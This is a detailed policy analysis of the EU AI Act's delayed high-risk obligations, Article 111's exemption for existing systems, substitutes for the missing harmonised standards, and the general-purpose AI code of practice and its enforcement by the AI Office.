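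In January 2026 the EDPB, the board of national data protection authorities, and the EDPS, which supervises the EU's own institutions, published a joint opinion on the proposal (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). They accepted that some of the reasons for delay might be "at least partially objective", in the words of a summary on the Romanian authority's website, dataprotection.ro. But they were concerned about fundamental rights in a field that changes so quickly. They asked the legislators to keep the delay short and to consider leaving some duties, such as transparency requirements, on the original timeline.

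That suggestion deserved more attention than it got, because the duties differ in how much they depend on standards. A provider can hardly show that a system is accurate enough without an agreed way to measure accuracy, but it can keep basic logs and write instructions explaining to an employer what the system is for and where it is known to fail. Parliament and the Council postponed all these requirements together. The authorities had more success on registration. The Commission had wanted to free providers from registering systems that fall under a listed use but that they judge not to be high-risk. The EDPB and EDPS opposed this, as did several civil society organisations, and the final law keeps a simplified registration.

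Consumer and human rights organisations opposed the delay more firmly. The European consumer organisation BEUC listed it among its concerns, and NGOs that answered the Commission's call for evidence disputed that the timeline needed revising. Corporate Europe Observatory, whose complaint about JTC 21 led to the Ombudsman's inquiry, and the German group LobbyControl called the wider package "an unprecedented attack on digital rights" and blamed the influence of large technology companies.

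CCIA Europe got the dates it asked for, but this is weak evidence that lobbying worked, because the Commission had already proposed them as backstops. The treatment of machinery is better evidence. The Commission's proposal left machinery under the AI Act's direct requirements. On 12 March 2026 several business organisations wrote to Parliament and the Council asking that product laws deal with AI in products that they already regulate, and in July the legislators did this for machinery. Businesses thus got part of what they had asked for beyond a delay, but the timing doesn't establish that the letter caused the change. There are also good reasons for the change itself, such as avoiding two overlapping sets of rules.

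Delay also sets a precedent. *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (Armangau, 2025) reported that experts and members of the European Parliament regretted the retreat from rules adopted only a year earlier. The legislators wrote in recital 40 that they wanted to avoid a second postponement. But their reasons for the first would be just as valid in the autumn of 2027 if several standards were still missing, and the companies that asked for more time could then ask again.

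Some critics think the rules themselves are a bigger problem than their dates. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that postponement doesn't fix its faults. Standards that must serve healthcare, policing and education may suit none of them, and few notified bodies can assess a product under several laws. A provider that lacked a standard in 2026 may still lack it at the end of 2027. In Raposo's view, complicated and uncertain rules hurt rights as well as business because they favour companies with plenty of lawyers and money.

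This criticism goes a little too far. The extra time has produced something, since the Commission cited the standard on quality management six weeks after the criticism appeared. The Digital Omnibus also changed some of the rules for products. But Raposo is right that the general standards remain hard to write, whatever the deadline. The criticism also doesn't fit the usual division, in which industry wants delay and defenders of rights oppose it. Someone who thinks the Act is too strict can object to the delay because it postpones the argument about what the Act should require.

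### Systems already on sale

The postponement also affects an existing exemption. Under Article 111, only the Act's bans on certain uses apply to a high-risk system that was on the market before the high-risk duties begin, unless the provider significantly changes the system's design. The cut-off date for Annex III systems has moved with the duties, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

Suppose one company first sells a tool for ranking job applicants in November 2027, and a competitor first sells a similar tool in January 2028. Before that sale, the competitor must deal with the tool's risks, examine its training data for bias, build in logging and human oversight, and carry out a conformity assessment. The first company does not have to do any of this unless it significantly redesigns its tool.

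The exemption also covers copies sold after November. The European Parliament and Council explain in recital 39 that it applies to the type and model of system, and that one unit lawfully sold in time is enough. The company can therefore keep selling the same tool to new customers in 2030 or 2035. Article 111 refers to "operators", which includes the employers that use the tool, so they too are exempt from the Act's duties for users of high-risk systems. An applicant rejected by the November tool in 2030 will have less protection than one rejected by the January tool on the same day.

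Despite the exemption, providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed.

It is hard to say what counts as a significant change. Under recital 39, the exemption lasts as long as the design "remains unchanged" and ends with a "significant change". A small change fits neither description. This ambiguity matters more for AI than for lifts, because providers update software constantly. If the company retrains its November tool every few months on recent applications, the tool may rank people quite differently while its design, in the ordinary sense of the word, stays the same. The Commission has announced guidelines on "substantial modification", a closely related term in the Act. Until the Commission or a court settles the matter, companies will probably read the exemption broadly.

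Article 111 gives companies a reason to put a first version on sale before the cut-off and then avoid redesigning it. Suppose a company discovers in 2029 that its tool underrates older applicants, and that correcting this requires a new design. The correction would end the exemption and oblige the company to bring the whole tool into line with the Act, so it might leave the fault uncorrected.

Laws often exempt existing products because it would be harsh to make firms rebuild what was lawful when they designed it. AI systems also become outdated quickly, and a hiring tool still running on its 2027 design may have few buyers by 2030. Market pressure could therefore end many exemptions sooner than the law does. Nobody has published an estimate of how many systems will qualify or how long they will stay in use.

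The delay can last much longer than 16 months for an individual system because the cut-off moved. The table shows when the high-risk duties apply to four systems, assuming their providers make no significant changes to them.

| System | Under the original dates | Under the new dates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hiring tool for private employers, first sold January 2027 | From first sale | Never |
| Tool that helps a public authority decide on benefits, first sold January 2027 | From first sale | By 2 August 2030 |
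| High-risk AI medical device for private clinics, first sold January 2028 | From first sale | Never |
| Hiring tool for private employers, first sold February 2028 | From first sale | From first sale |

The benefits tool can therefore operate for more than three and a half years without the safeguards it would have needed from the start. Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the data protection authorities recalled in their joint opinion that they had previously objected to exempting existing systems. The legislators still kept the exemption for these systems.

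### Safety while the duties are on hold

Annex III covers uses in which a mistake can change someone's life. Besides hiring and biometrics, they include school admissions, credit scoring, public benefits, policing, asylum and the running of critical infrastructure. Until December 2027, the Act does not require providers of these systems to manage risks, examine their data for bias, keep logs, explain the system's limits to buyers, make human oversight possible or reach an appropriate level of accuracy. No authority can use the Act to enforce these requirements before then, but many providers will meet some of them anyway, because customers demand it or because they are preparing for the law.

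Since July 2026, the Digital Omnibus has allowed providers of high-risk systems, under strict conditions, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity or health in order to detect and correct bias. The Act does not require them to look for bias until December 2027, but the legislators wanted to let them prepare for their duties.

Other laws still cover part of the gap. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person. It also requires organisations to tell people how their data is used. A job applicant whom software rejects automatically can rely on the GDPR. The law is less clear when software only ranks the applicants and a recruiter reads the top 20 applications, even though the lower-ranked applicants may never have had a chance.

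Equality law forbids discrimination in recruitment whether a person or a program causes it, but discrimination is hard to prove. A rejected applicant must normally present facts that suggest discrimination before the employer has to disprove it, and someone who has seen only a rejection email has few. Article 77 of the AI Act, which was meant to help, lets equality bodies obtain the documentation that providers keep under the Act, through the market surveillance authority. But as long as providers have no duty to write this documentation for high-risk systems, there may be nothing to obtain. Equality bodies can still use any powers they have under other laws to question a company directly.

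Liability law applies after harm has occurred. The EU's revised product liability rules cover software and are due to apply to products sold after 9 December 2026. They compensate for injury, damaged property and lost data, so they are more useful to a patient injured by a faulty device than to an applicant wrongly passed over for a job. They also make it easier to prove a defect if the product breaches mandatory safety requirements, but an injured person can't use a breach of the AI Act's high-risk requirements this way until those requirements apply.

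Product law already covers the systems in Annex I. A medical device or a lift must meet its own safety rules with or without AI, and a notified body often checks it. The European Parliament and Council say in recital 37 that the AI Act adds protection against problems specific to AI, including bias, unpredictable behaviour and attacks by outsiders. The postponement delays this added protection by a year. It removes more protection from the uses in Annex III, because most of them have no such product law. For example, software that ranks job applicants can go on sale without any prior safety check.

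AI that places targeted job advertisements, a use listed in Annex III, has already caused documented harm. In 2025 the Dutch and French equality bodies found against Facebook over this use. They did so without the AI Act, which suggests that existing law has some force. But by then women had already missed advertisements for jobs such as mechanic, and the high-risk duties would require a provider to look for such a pattern in advance.

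The postponement did not cause that harm, which might have continued even under the original date. Facebook's system was on the market well before August 2026, so Article 111 would probably have exempted it until Meta significantly changed its design. People assessed by newer systems lose the most from the delay, especially if those systems are released between August 2026 and December 2027.

No public figures show how many people that is, how often high-risk systems harm them, or how much of the harm the postponed duties would have prevented. The Commission expected its proposal to leave the Act's effect on fundamental rights unchanged, because the proposal did not change which systems the Act regulates or what the Act requires of them. But it did change when the requirements apply, and they protect nobody before then. Providers of high-risk systems would have had to report serious incidents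 from August 2026, which would have supplied some of the missing figures, but they will now not have to do so until the postponed duties apply.

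## What stands in for the missing high-risk standards

In early December 2026, a provider of high-risk AI can follow only one cited standard, which covers quality management. For the Act's other requirements, such as accuracy and human oversight, the provider needs another way to work out what the law requires and to show that it complies. The table lists the alternatives.

| Substitute | Who writes it | Legal weight | What it leaves out |
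| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common specifications | The Commission | Presumption of conformity | Everything so far, as none exist for AI |
| Guidelines | The Commission | Not binding | How to meet the requirements |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC | None under the AI Act | Requirements for the individual system |
| Private assessment catalogues | Research institutes and companies | None | Any official acceptance of the result |
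| Drafts and uncited standards | CEN and CENELEC | None before citation | Certainty about the final text |

The Digital Omnibus added two interim rules, one for notified bodies and one for machinery.

### Common specifications

Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission write technical rules itself, called common specifications, only if it has asked the standards bodies for a standard and they have refused, missed the deadline or delivered something inadequate. According to Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, the Commission also cannot adopt common specifications if it expects a harmonised standard to be published in the time that adopting them would take.

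The condition about deadlines has been met since the end of August 2025, when CEN and CENELEC failed to deliver the standards. The condition about timing is harder to judge because it depends on a forecast. In October 2025 the two organisations were aiming for late 2026, and as long as the Commission believed them, it had weak grounds to act. Its grounds are stronger now because the bias standard, for example, is unlikely to be ready for citation before the second half of 2027.

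In early 2026 the European Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no current plans for common specifications, and its officials told EU lawmakers the same, according to MLex's *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays*. The Commission cited the value of consensus and said that any alternative to the standards had to be available when the duties began to apply. It said it could issue guidance to fill the gaps caused by the delay, and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards proved inadequate.

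Time was a serious constraint in early 2026, because the first duties were due in August. It has been a much weaker one since July, when Parliament and the Council postponed those duties by 16 months. The Commission's plan is also awkwardly ordered, because it would reconsider whether to write its own rules after receiving a bad standard but offered only guidance for a standard that never arrives.

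Outside AI, the EU is moving to allow common specifications under more product laws, and it has already adopted some for medical products. Kommerskollegium's *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade, counts ten product laws that provide for them and sixteen more to which the Commission proposed to add them. The proposal is part of the Omnibus IV package, which covers lifts, radio equipment and protective equipment, among other products. According to the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus IV* (2026), negotiators for Parliament and the Council agreed on a compromise on 9 June 2026, and the member states' ambassadors confirmed it on 26 June. The package doesn't amend Article 41, but some of the products it covers may contain high-risk AI.

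One of Kommerskollegium's three main objections to the original proposal was that it did not clearly require the Commission to try harmonised standards first. The compromise partly answers this by describing common specifications as an "exceptional fall-back solution" for cases where harmonised standards are missing or insufficient. But it also contains a temporary clause that lets the Commission skip the request to the European standards bodies. The Commission could use this clause as a last resort if international standards organisations don't cooperate and Europe therefore can't adopt their standards.

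That clause responds to a copyright dispute, another of Kommerskollegium's concerns. After the Court of Justice ruled in March 2024 that the public must have access to harmonised standards, ISO and IEC sued the Commission to protect their rights in the texts. Kommerskollegium reports that, since the judgment, the Commission had received no standards for citation that were based on ISO or IEC work. Common specifications don't avoid the problem. If the Commission copies ISO text into a law that anyone can read for free, it risks another lawsuit. If it avoids the text, European rules may diverge from those used elsewhere, which could conflict with the World Trade Organization's requirement to base technical regulations on international standards.

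Kommerskollegium also objected that nobody had settled who would draft common specifications or whom they would have to consult. A harmonised standard goes through committees and a public enquiry, while the Commission adopts common specifications by implementing act. The negotiators addressed a small part of this objection by agreeing that the Commission should publish information about the contractors that help it draft specifications under the last-resort clause.

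The copyright dispute could also delay the AI standards. Kilian and colleagues estimated that about two thirds of JTC 21's work items build on ISO or IEC standards or are joint projects with them. The only standard the Commission has cited, EN 18286, is a European text, so its citation doesn't show that the others will be cited as easily.

### The Commission's guidelines

The Commission prefers to fill the gap with guidelines, but these have been late too. The Act required it to explain by 2 February 2026 how to decide whether a system is high-risk. A week before the deadline, Renate Nikolay, a senior official, hinted at a delay and said the guidance had to provide legal certainty, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. The Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk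 AI systems* (2026) on 19 May.

The Commission first asked for comments on the draft guidelines by 23 June and then extended the consultation to 23 July. *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, gave the end of 2026 as the target for the final version. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* gives the Commission's own lag as a key reason the Digital Omnibus passed so quickly. The Commission itself had blamed the postponement on late standards and late national authorities.

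The draft explains the two ways a system can become high-risk, through product law and through the list in Annex III, and gives examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. The examples are useful because a system on the list is high-risk only if it poses a significant risk of harm. A provider whose software only prepares files for a human decision maker can use them to check whether it may treat the software as outside the rules.

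The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. But Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, a law firm's commentary, notes that national authorities are expected to follow them. Under Article 99 of the Act, member states must take them into account in their rules on penalties. A provider that has followed the guidelines is therefore in a better position than one that has made up its own test, although it gets no presumption of conformity.

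The larger weakness is their subject. They help a provider find out whether it must meet the requirements for high-risk systems, but not how to meet them. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026), in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, note that the Commission will deal with the compliance duties in later guidance. Two of the later texts have deadlines in the Digital Omnibus:

- By 1 August 2027 the Commission must explain how manufacturers can fit the AI Act's requirements into the risk and quality management they already do under product law. That is a year before the duties for their AI begin.
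- By 2 September 2027 it must publish guidance and a voluntary template for monitoring systems after sale. Providers of hiring tools and other Annex III systems will then have three months left.

Officials writing guidance on accuracy or bias would face the same questions that JTC 21 has struggled with. They could answer them faster than a committee that needs consensus, but they might also avoid answering them, because guidelines can stay general.

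### ISO/IEC 42001 and private catalogues

The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation, as a basis for the quality management duty in Article 17. It found "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the purpose of the management system.

Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects several hundred applicants a year, none of whom ever finds out. A company that considers only risks to itself might rank this fault low because it is unlikely to lead to lawsuits, lost customers or bad publicity. Under the AI Act, the harm to the applicants is itself the risk, and the company has to deal with it even if it never costs the company anything.

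Willy Tadema describes two more differences in *Compliance you cannot demonstrate is compliance you do not have* (2026). In the ISO tradition, quality means how well a product meets the needs of customers and other interested parties, whereas in EN 18286 it means compliance with the AI Act. EN 18286 also requires the organisation to ensure that each high-risk system complies throughout its life, because the product must meet the law, while ISO/IEC 42001 concentrates on the organisation. Kilian and colleagues identify a similar mismatch in ISO/IEC 23894, the international guidance on AI risk management, which is why JTC 21 is writing its own standard on that subject.

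*Creating Competitive AI Act Standards*, a paper by the German industry association Bitkom, calls for relying on existing industry practices wherever possible. The EU can follow this advice only to a limited extent, because existing practices may be sound and still protect the wrong party.

Companies nevertheless have reasons to buy certification to ISO/IEC 42001, which has been available for years. CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, a law firm's analysis, notes that an annex in the draft of EN 18286 maps its clauses to ISO/IEC 42001, so most organisations can adapt what they have. A certificate can also reassure customers. Kilian and colleagues expect even providers outside the high-risk category to seek certification for that reason and to limit their liability. But buyers may mistake the certificate for proof that a particular system complies with the AI Act.

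Some private catalogues assess the AI system more directly. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) tried one from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue works like a long questionnaire in which an assessor collects evidence on six subjects, including fairness, reliability and data protection. They applied it to software that reads emotions from faces for an art installation, where a film changes according to the viewer's expression.

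The original software was no longer maintained, so the assessors rebuilt its neural network and assessed the copy. They found that the data contained too little information about race, age and other characteristics to test whether the system worked equally well for different people. They switched to data labelled with those characteristics, improved the model and assessed it again. The new version was more accurate and met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness, the only two subjects they examined. Testing also revealed problems that a review of the documents could have missed.

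Autischer and colleagues conclude that the catalogue is good preparation but can't replace harmonised standards. Fraunhofer completed it before the Act was final, and no authority has to accept the result of an assessment that uses it. Emotion recognition is also one of the biometric uses in point 1 of Annex III, for which providers must go to a notified body if they have no standards or common specifications to follow. Even a careful self-assessment would therefore not be enough to put this system on the market once the duties apply.

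### Drafts, uncited standards and interim rules

A standard has no legal effect until the Commission cites it, but a provider can use a draft to decide what to build and what to record, and can later offer that work as evidence. The draft of EN 18286 went out for comment at the end of October 2025, according to Lumenova AI (2025), which sells AI governance software. A company that started then had almost a year to prepare before the Commission cited the final text. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, explains that a quality management system built on the draft would serve both self-assessment and assessment by a notified body.

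The company bears the cost if the text changes. It also has to wait for the public enquiry to see the drafts, while companies with experts in JTC 21 can follow them from the beginning. Since nine of the ten subjects have no finished standard, this advantage could last for some time.

The Digital Omnibus tries to solve the shortage of outside assessors. A notified body already authorised under one of the product laws in Section A of Annex I, such as those for medical devices and lifts, may now assess high-risk AI in those products. Authorities must have checked the body's independence and competence against the relevant parts of the AI Act during that authorisation process. The body must also apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

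In recital 18, the European Parliament and Council describe this power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026. On that reading, it ends six months before the duties for AI in regulated products begin in August 2028, so it would help only manufacturers that want an early assessment. Article 43 itself sets a deadline for the application but no clear end to the power. Perhaps a body that applies in time can continue while it waits for a decision, but it would be unwise to rely on that without confirmation.

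The arrangement covers only the products in Annex I, so it doesn't help with biometric systems listed only in Annex III. A body must be designated under the AI Act before it can assess those systems, yet their providers need notified bodies in December 2027, eight months earlier than providers of Annex I products.

Machinery, which the legislators took out of the AI Act's direct requirements, has its own interim rule. Until the machinery law has its own standards or common specifications for AI, a manufacturer can follow those cited or adopted under the AI Act and receive a presumption that its AI meets the machinery requirements. Manufacturers therefore don't have to wait for separate machinery standards, but the rule is of limited use for now because only the AI Act standard on quality management exists so far.

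### The interviews with 23 organisations

Kilian and colleagues interviewed 23 European organisations that develop or deploy AI, including the French model developer Mistral and the German defence company Helsing. The organisations had between 5 and about 4,000 staff and worked in fields such as healthcare, finance, manufacturing, legal services and the public sector. The study appeared in March 2025, when the duties for Annex III systems were still set to apply from August 2026 and the standards were expected around the start of 2026.

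Most interviewees thought that timetable impractical. They would have had about six to eight months between receiving the standards and having to meet the duties, and they estimated that complying with one technical standard typically takes 12 months. JTC 21 was working on about 35 documents. Providers in regulated fields such as medical devices were more confident because they already had staff and procedures for compliance.

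Growing start-ups active in several high-risk industries had been preparing for the expected standards since mid-2023, but very young companies found it hard to plan at all without a clear timetable and detailed guidance. Many interviewees did not know what evidence an authority would accept, particularly for bias and robustness. One manufacturer could document how it had developed its AI but didn't know which methods it could use to validate the system's performance.

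Providers expected to pay about €100,000 a year for compliance staff, on top of 10 to 20 per cent of the founders' or managers' time. A medical technology company estimated that certification would cost more than €200,000, and legal technology companies estimated annual costs of €200,000 to €300,000. *Making digital regulation work*, a summary on the OECD's AI website, reports these figures as annual costs for small and medium-sized firms "starting at approximately €200k", which is higher than the lowest estimate in the study. The figures are forecasts of the cost of complying with standards, so they don't measure the cost of having no standards.

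Few of the organisations had taken part in writing the standards. Small and medium-sized providers said they took part rarely or irregularly because they lacked money, staff and knowledge of the process. Some described the discussions as "one-sided" in favour of large companies.

The study's twenty-three organisations can't represent the European AI industry, and companies have an interest in describing a deadline as impossible. Some of the researchers share that interest. Kilian sits on the board of the German AI Association and runs CertifAI, a company that tests AI systems. Ebel also works for CertifAI, and Jäck works for the General Catalyst Institute, the policy arm of an investment firm. The paper recommended more time for companies and more help for small ones. But CertifAI's business depends on companies having requirements to test against, so these interests don't all favour weaker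 rules.

The estimate of 12 months is plausible because it rests partly on experience with existing standards such as ISO/IEC 27001, on information security. A provider of an Annex III system that needs 12 months to prepare for 2 December 2027 needed the standards by 2 December 2026, when only one was available. For the other nine subjects, the postponement has not given providers the preparation time that the interviewees asked for, and any standards JTC 21 delivers next year will come too late to change that.

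### Who gains influence

Legally, a missing standard strengthens the authorities' position, because the provider has no presumption of conformity to rely on. But providers assess most high-risk systems themselves, so authorities see their reasoning only if they ask for it. Authorities will also find it hard to fault a provider's measure of bias when nobody has agreed on the right one.

Without the standards, providers have to interpret the Act themselves first, and a large provider is much better able to produce a defensible interpretation. It can pay for tests and legal opinions, and it can send people to JTC 21, the committee writing the standards, to learn what they will probably require. If several large companies adopt the same practice, the committee may later write it into the standards as the "state of the art". A small firm is more likely to buy its interpretation from a consultant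 or certification company. Those businesses gain customers from the uncertainty, but they influence how small firms understand the rules more than they influence the rules themselves.

Notified bodies have the most power over a single product. When there are no standards for a biometric system, a notified body decides whether the provider can sell it and has to choose many of the criteria itself. But this power covers only a few kinds of system, and a provider can normally apply to a different body.

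The Weizenbaum Institute's *Position Paper on European AI Regulation* (2025) warns that relying on technical standards and conformity assessment risks shifting regulatory power to private actors. So far, the absence of standards seems to have shifted more power to them for self-assessed systems, because large companies can develop their own practices without the compromises a standards committee would have forced on them. The Commission could change this with detailed guidelines or common specifications, and it still has time to write at least some of them because the duties are a year away.

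## The code of practice for general-purpose AI models

General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many kinds of task, and other companies build them into their own products. The AI Act has separate rules for these models, and the legislators who wrote it planned for a code of practice to explain how developers can comply. The code was finished in July 2025, a year before the first standard for high-risk systems.

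### A substitute written into the law

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose AI models. According to European Parliament Research, Parliament and the Council added one during the negotiations. The chapter's duties began to apply just one year after the Act entered into force, so harmonised standards could hardly have been ready by then.

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document the model, give information to the companies that build on it, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the model's training data. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, meaning those so capable that they could cause harm on a large scale. These providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. A model falls into this group if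 its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations or if the Commission designates it (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, *AI Agents Under EU Law*, 2026).

Both articles let a provider rely on a code of practice to show compliance until a harmonised standard is published. Article 56 makes the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, responsible for getting the code written.

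| Route | Available in December 2026 | Legal effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmonised standard | No | Presumption of conformity |
| Code of practice | Yes | A recognised way to show compliance, without the presumption |
| The provider's own method | Yes | The provider must show the Commission that it is adequate |

A developer that followed the code instead of a cited standard must be ready to defend its tests if, for example, the AI Office suspects that it hardly tested whether its model could help with cyberattacks.

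Signing the code still has practical value. The AI Office can check a signatory's conduct against a text it already knows, and under Article 101 the Commission takes commitments in a code into account when it sets a fine. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) calls the code the "default and straightforward" way to demonstrate compliance, although the code is voluntary.

### How the code was written

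The Commission appointed independent experts to chair the drafting, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Drafting started at the end of September 2024 with about a thousand participants from AI companies, civil society, universities and elsewhere. They joined four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on systemic risk. The chairs published drafts in November and December 2024 and in March 2025.

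Article 56 required the code to be ready by 2 May 2025. The Commission published it on 10 July, ten weeks late, and the duties began to apply on 2 August. A company about to release a model therefore had just over three weeks with the final text, though it could have prepared from the March draft. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, turned that draft into a template for company safety policies and later updated it to match the final code (METR, 2025).

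The short notice also mattered less because the AI Office could not enforce the duties for another year. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's website.

Even with the delay, the code took a little over nine months, compared with 3.1 years for the first AI standard from JTC 21. This is probably mainly because the chairs collected comments from the participants but could decide without their agreement, whereas a standards committee works by consensus and national bodies then vote. Article 56 of the law, as adopted in 2024, also put some pressure on everyone involved by letting the Commission set common rules of its own if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025.

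### What changed between the drafts

The second draft attached performance indicators to its measures, which would have given outsiders something concrete to check. The third draft, of 11 March 2025, removed them. According to Lexis+ (2025), it also asked providers to set their own criteria for judging whether a systemic risk is acceptable, and the revisions gave them room in how they achieve the code's aims. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the changes as mainly streamlining the structure, clarifying the text and adding essential details.

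Both descriptions can be true, because removing an indicator simplifies the text but also makes a broken commitment harder to prove. The final version was shorter again, with 10 commitments on safety and security, down from 16 in the third draft.

The drafters also changed which risks every provider must examine. The second draft's list included large-scale illegal discrimination. The third moved it to a list of further risks that providers could consider, and kept four on the compulsory list:

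- help with cyberattacks
- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- harmful manipulation of people

Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that this made the protection of fundamental rights optional. The final code partly meets their objection. It requires providers to consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for systemic risks, but it does not put discrimination back on the compulsory list.

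It is harder to establish who obtained the other changes. Google and Meta had publicly criticised the drafts early in 2025, and the third draft moved in the direction they wanted. In April that year, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that model developers had been invited to separate workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had fewer chances to speak. That shows unequal access, but the drafters did not publish which comments led to which changes. They may also have decided on their own that fixed indicators for such a young field would soon be out of date.

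### The safety and security chapter

The chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. A provider that signs it must first write a framework for assessing and limiting the risks of its models and give it to the AI Office. The provider then goes through the same process for each new model.

A company preparing a model that is good at writing software, for example, starts by identifying the systemic risks. It must examine the four on the compulsory list and look for others, and for each one it describes scenarios that could lead to harm. For cyberattacks, a scenario might be a criminal using the model to break into a hospital's network.

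The signatory then analyses each risk by collecting what is known about similar models, testing its own model and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. Some of the tests should be open-ended, so that they could reveal unexpected abilities. Under the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), a signatory's methods will usually have to match or exceed the state of the art. A signatory may use a less advanced method only if that method conclusively rules out systemic risk.

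The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable. To do this, it defines risk levels in advance, usually by what the model can do. The levels must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached, and the company must allow a safety margin. Under the fourth commitment, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, it must use this assessment to decide whether to continue developing, releasing or using the model.

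If the risk is too high, the company has to reduce it, for example by filtering dangerous material out of the training data, monitoring how customers use the model or giving access only to selected users. It must also protect the model from theft, including by its own staff. By the time it releases the model, the company sends the AI Office a model report, which explains the assessment and why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable.

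After release, the company keeps monitoring the model and reports serious incidents. The first report is due within 2 days of learning that the model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The limit is 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

| Step | What the chapter fixes | What the company decides |
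| --- | --- | --- |
| Identify risks | Four compulsory risks | Which other risks are systemic |
| Analyse and test | State-of-the-art methods, normally some outside evaluation | Which tests to run and how to interpret them |
| Accept or reject | Measurable levels, one of them not yet reached | Where the levels lie and how much risk is acceptable |
| Reduce the risk | Protection against outside criminals and insiders | Most of the safety measures |
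| Report to the AI Office | The contents of the model report and when it is due | What evidence to rely on |
| Report incidents | Deadlines of two to 15 days | Whether an event is serious, at least at first |

The chapter is therefore fairly specific about procedure but lets each company set the most important limit. One developer might treat the risk of cyberattacks as unacceptable once its model can find unknown flaws in ordinary software. Another might wait until its model can take over a well-defended company network unaided. Both could meet the requirement for measurable levels, even though the second would release a far more dangerous model.

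This freedom has two limits. The company must justify its levels to the AI Office, and because the code refers to the state of the art, a method can become inadequate when other developers adopt a better one. But the second limit depends on what the leading companies choose to do, and it works better for tests than for deciding how much risk is acceptable, where there is no established good practice. METR cautions that its template, which draws mainly on the chapter, does not necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework.

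Outside evaluation is the most obvious way to check a company's judgement. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a survey of experts that appeared while the code was being drafted, found that between 62 and 87 per cent, depending on the type of risk, agreed that independent audits before release would effectively reduce that risk, and 98 per cent thought such audits technically feasible. The final code provides for independent evaluators, but a company can do without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has looked for qualified evaluators early enough and found none.

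### Who signed and who refused

By the start of August 2025, about two dozen companies had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google signed but warned that the code and the Act could slow AI development in Europe. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the Commission's first list of signatories.

Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went well beyond what the Act requires. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It said that it supported AI safety, but that the rest of the code was harmful to innovation and the copyright rules were an overreach.

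Refusing to sign the code does not exempt a company from the Act. Meta has to show in some other way that it meets Article 53 and, for its most capable models, Article 55. xAI has to do the same for transparency and copyright. This creates more work for the AI Office, which has to assess a method that only one company uses.

xAI's choice may say something about the chapters. The chapter it accepted lets a company set its own limits for risk. The copyright chapter gives less room, since it obliges signatories, for example, to respect the machine-readable signals with which websites tell crawlers to keep out. Copyright rules also affect the supply of training data directly, so a company that does not mind safety rules could still have a strong reason to reject them.

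### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, which postponed the duties for high-risk systems, left this date alone. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out the powers:

- The Commission can demand documents and information (Article 91).
- It can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and demand access to the model (Article 92).
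- It can order a provider to comply, reduce a risk, restrict a model in the EU, withdraw it or recall it (Article 93).
- It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101).

The Commission can fine providers for breaking the main duties, giving misleading answers or refusing access. Before ordering measures under Article 93, it normally holds a structured dialogue in which the provider can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding.

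The AI Office first used its powers on 24 August, when it sent formal requests for information. Some went to developers of the most advanced models. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said these requests covered protection of the models against theft, outside evaluators' access to them and monitoring after release. The AI Office also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. These companies had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

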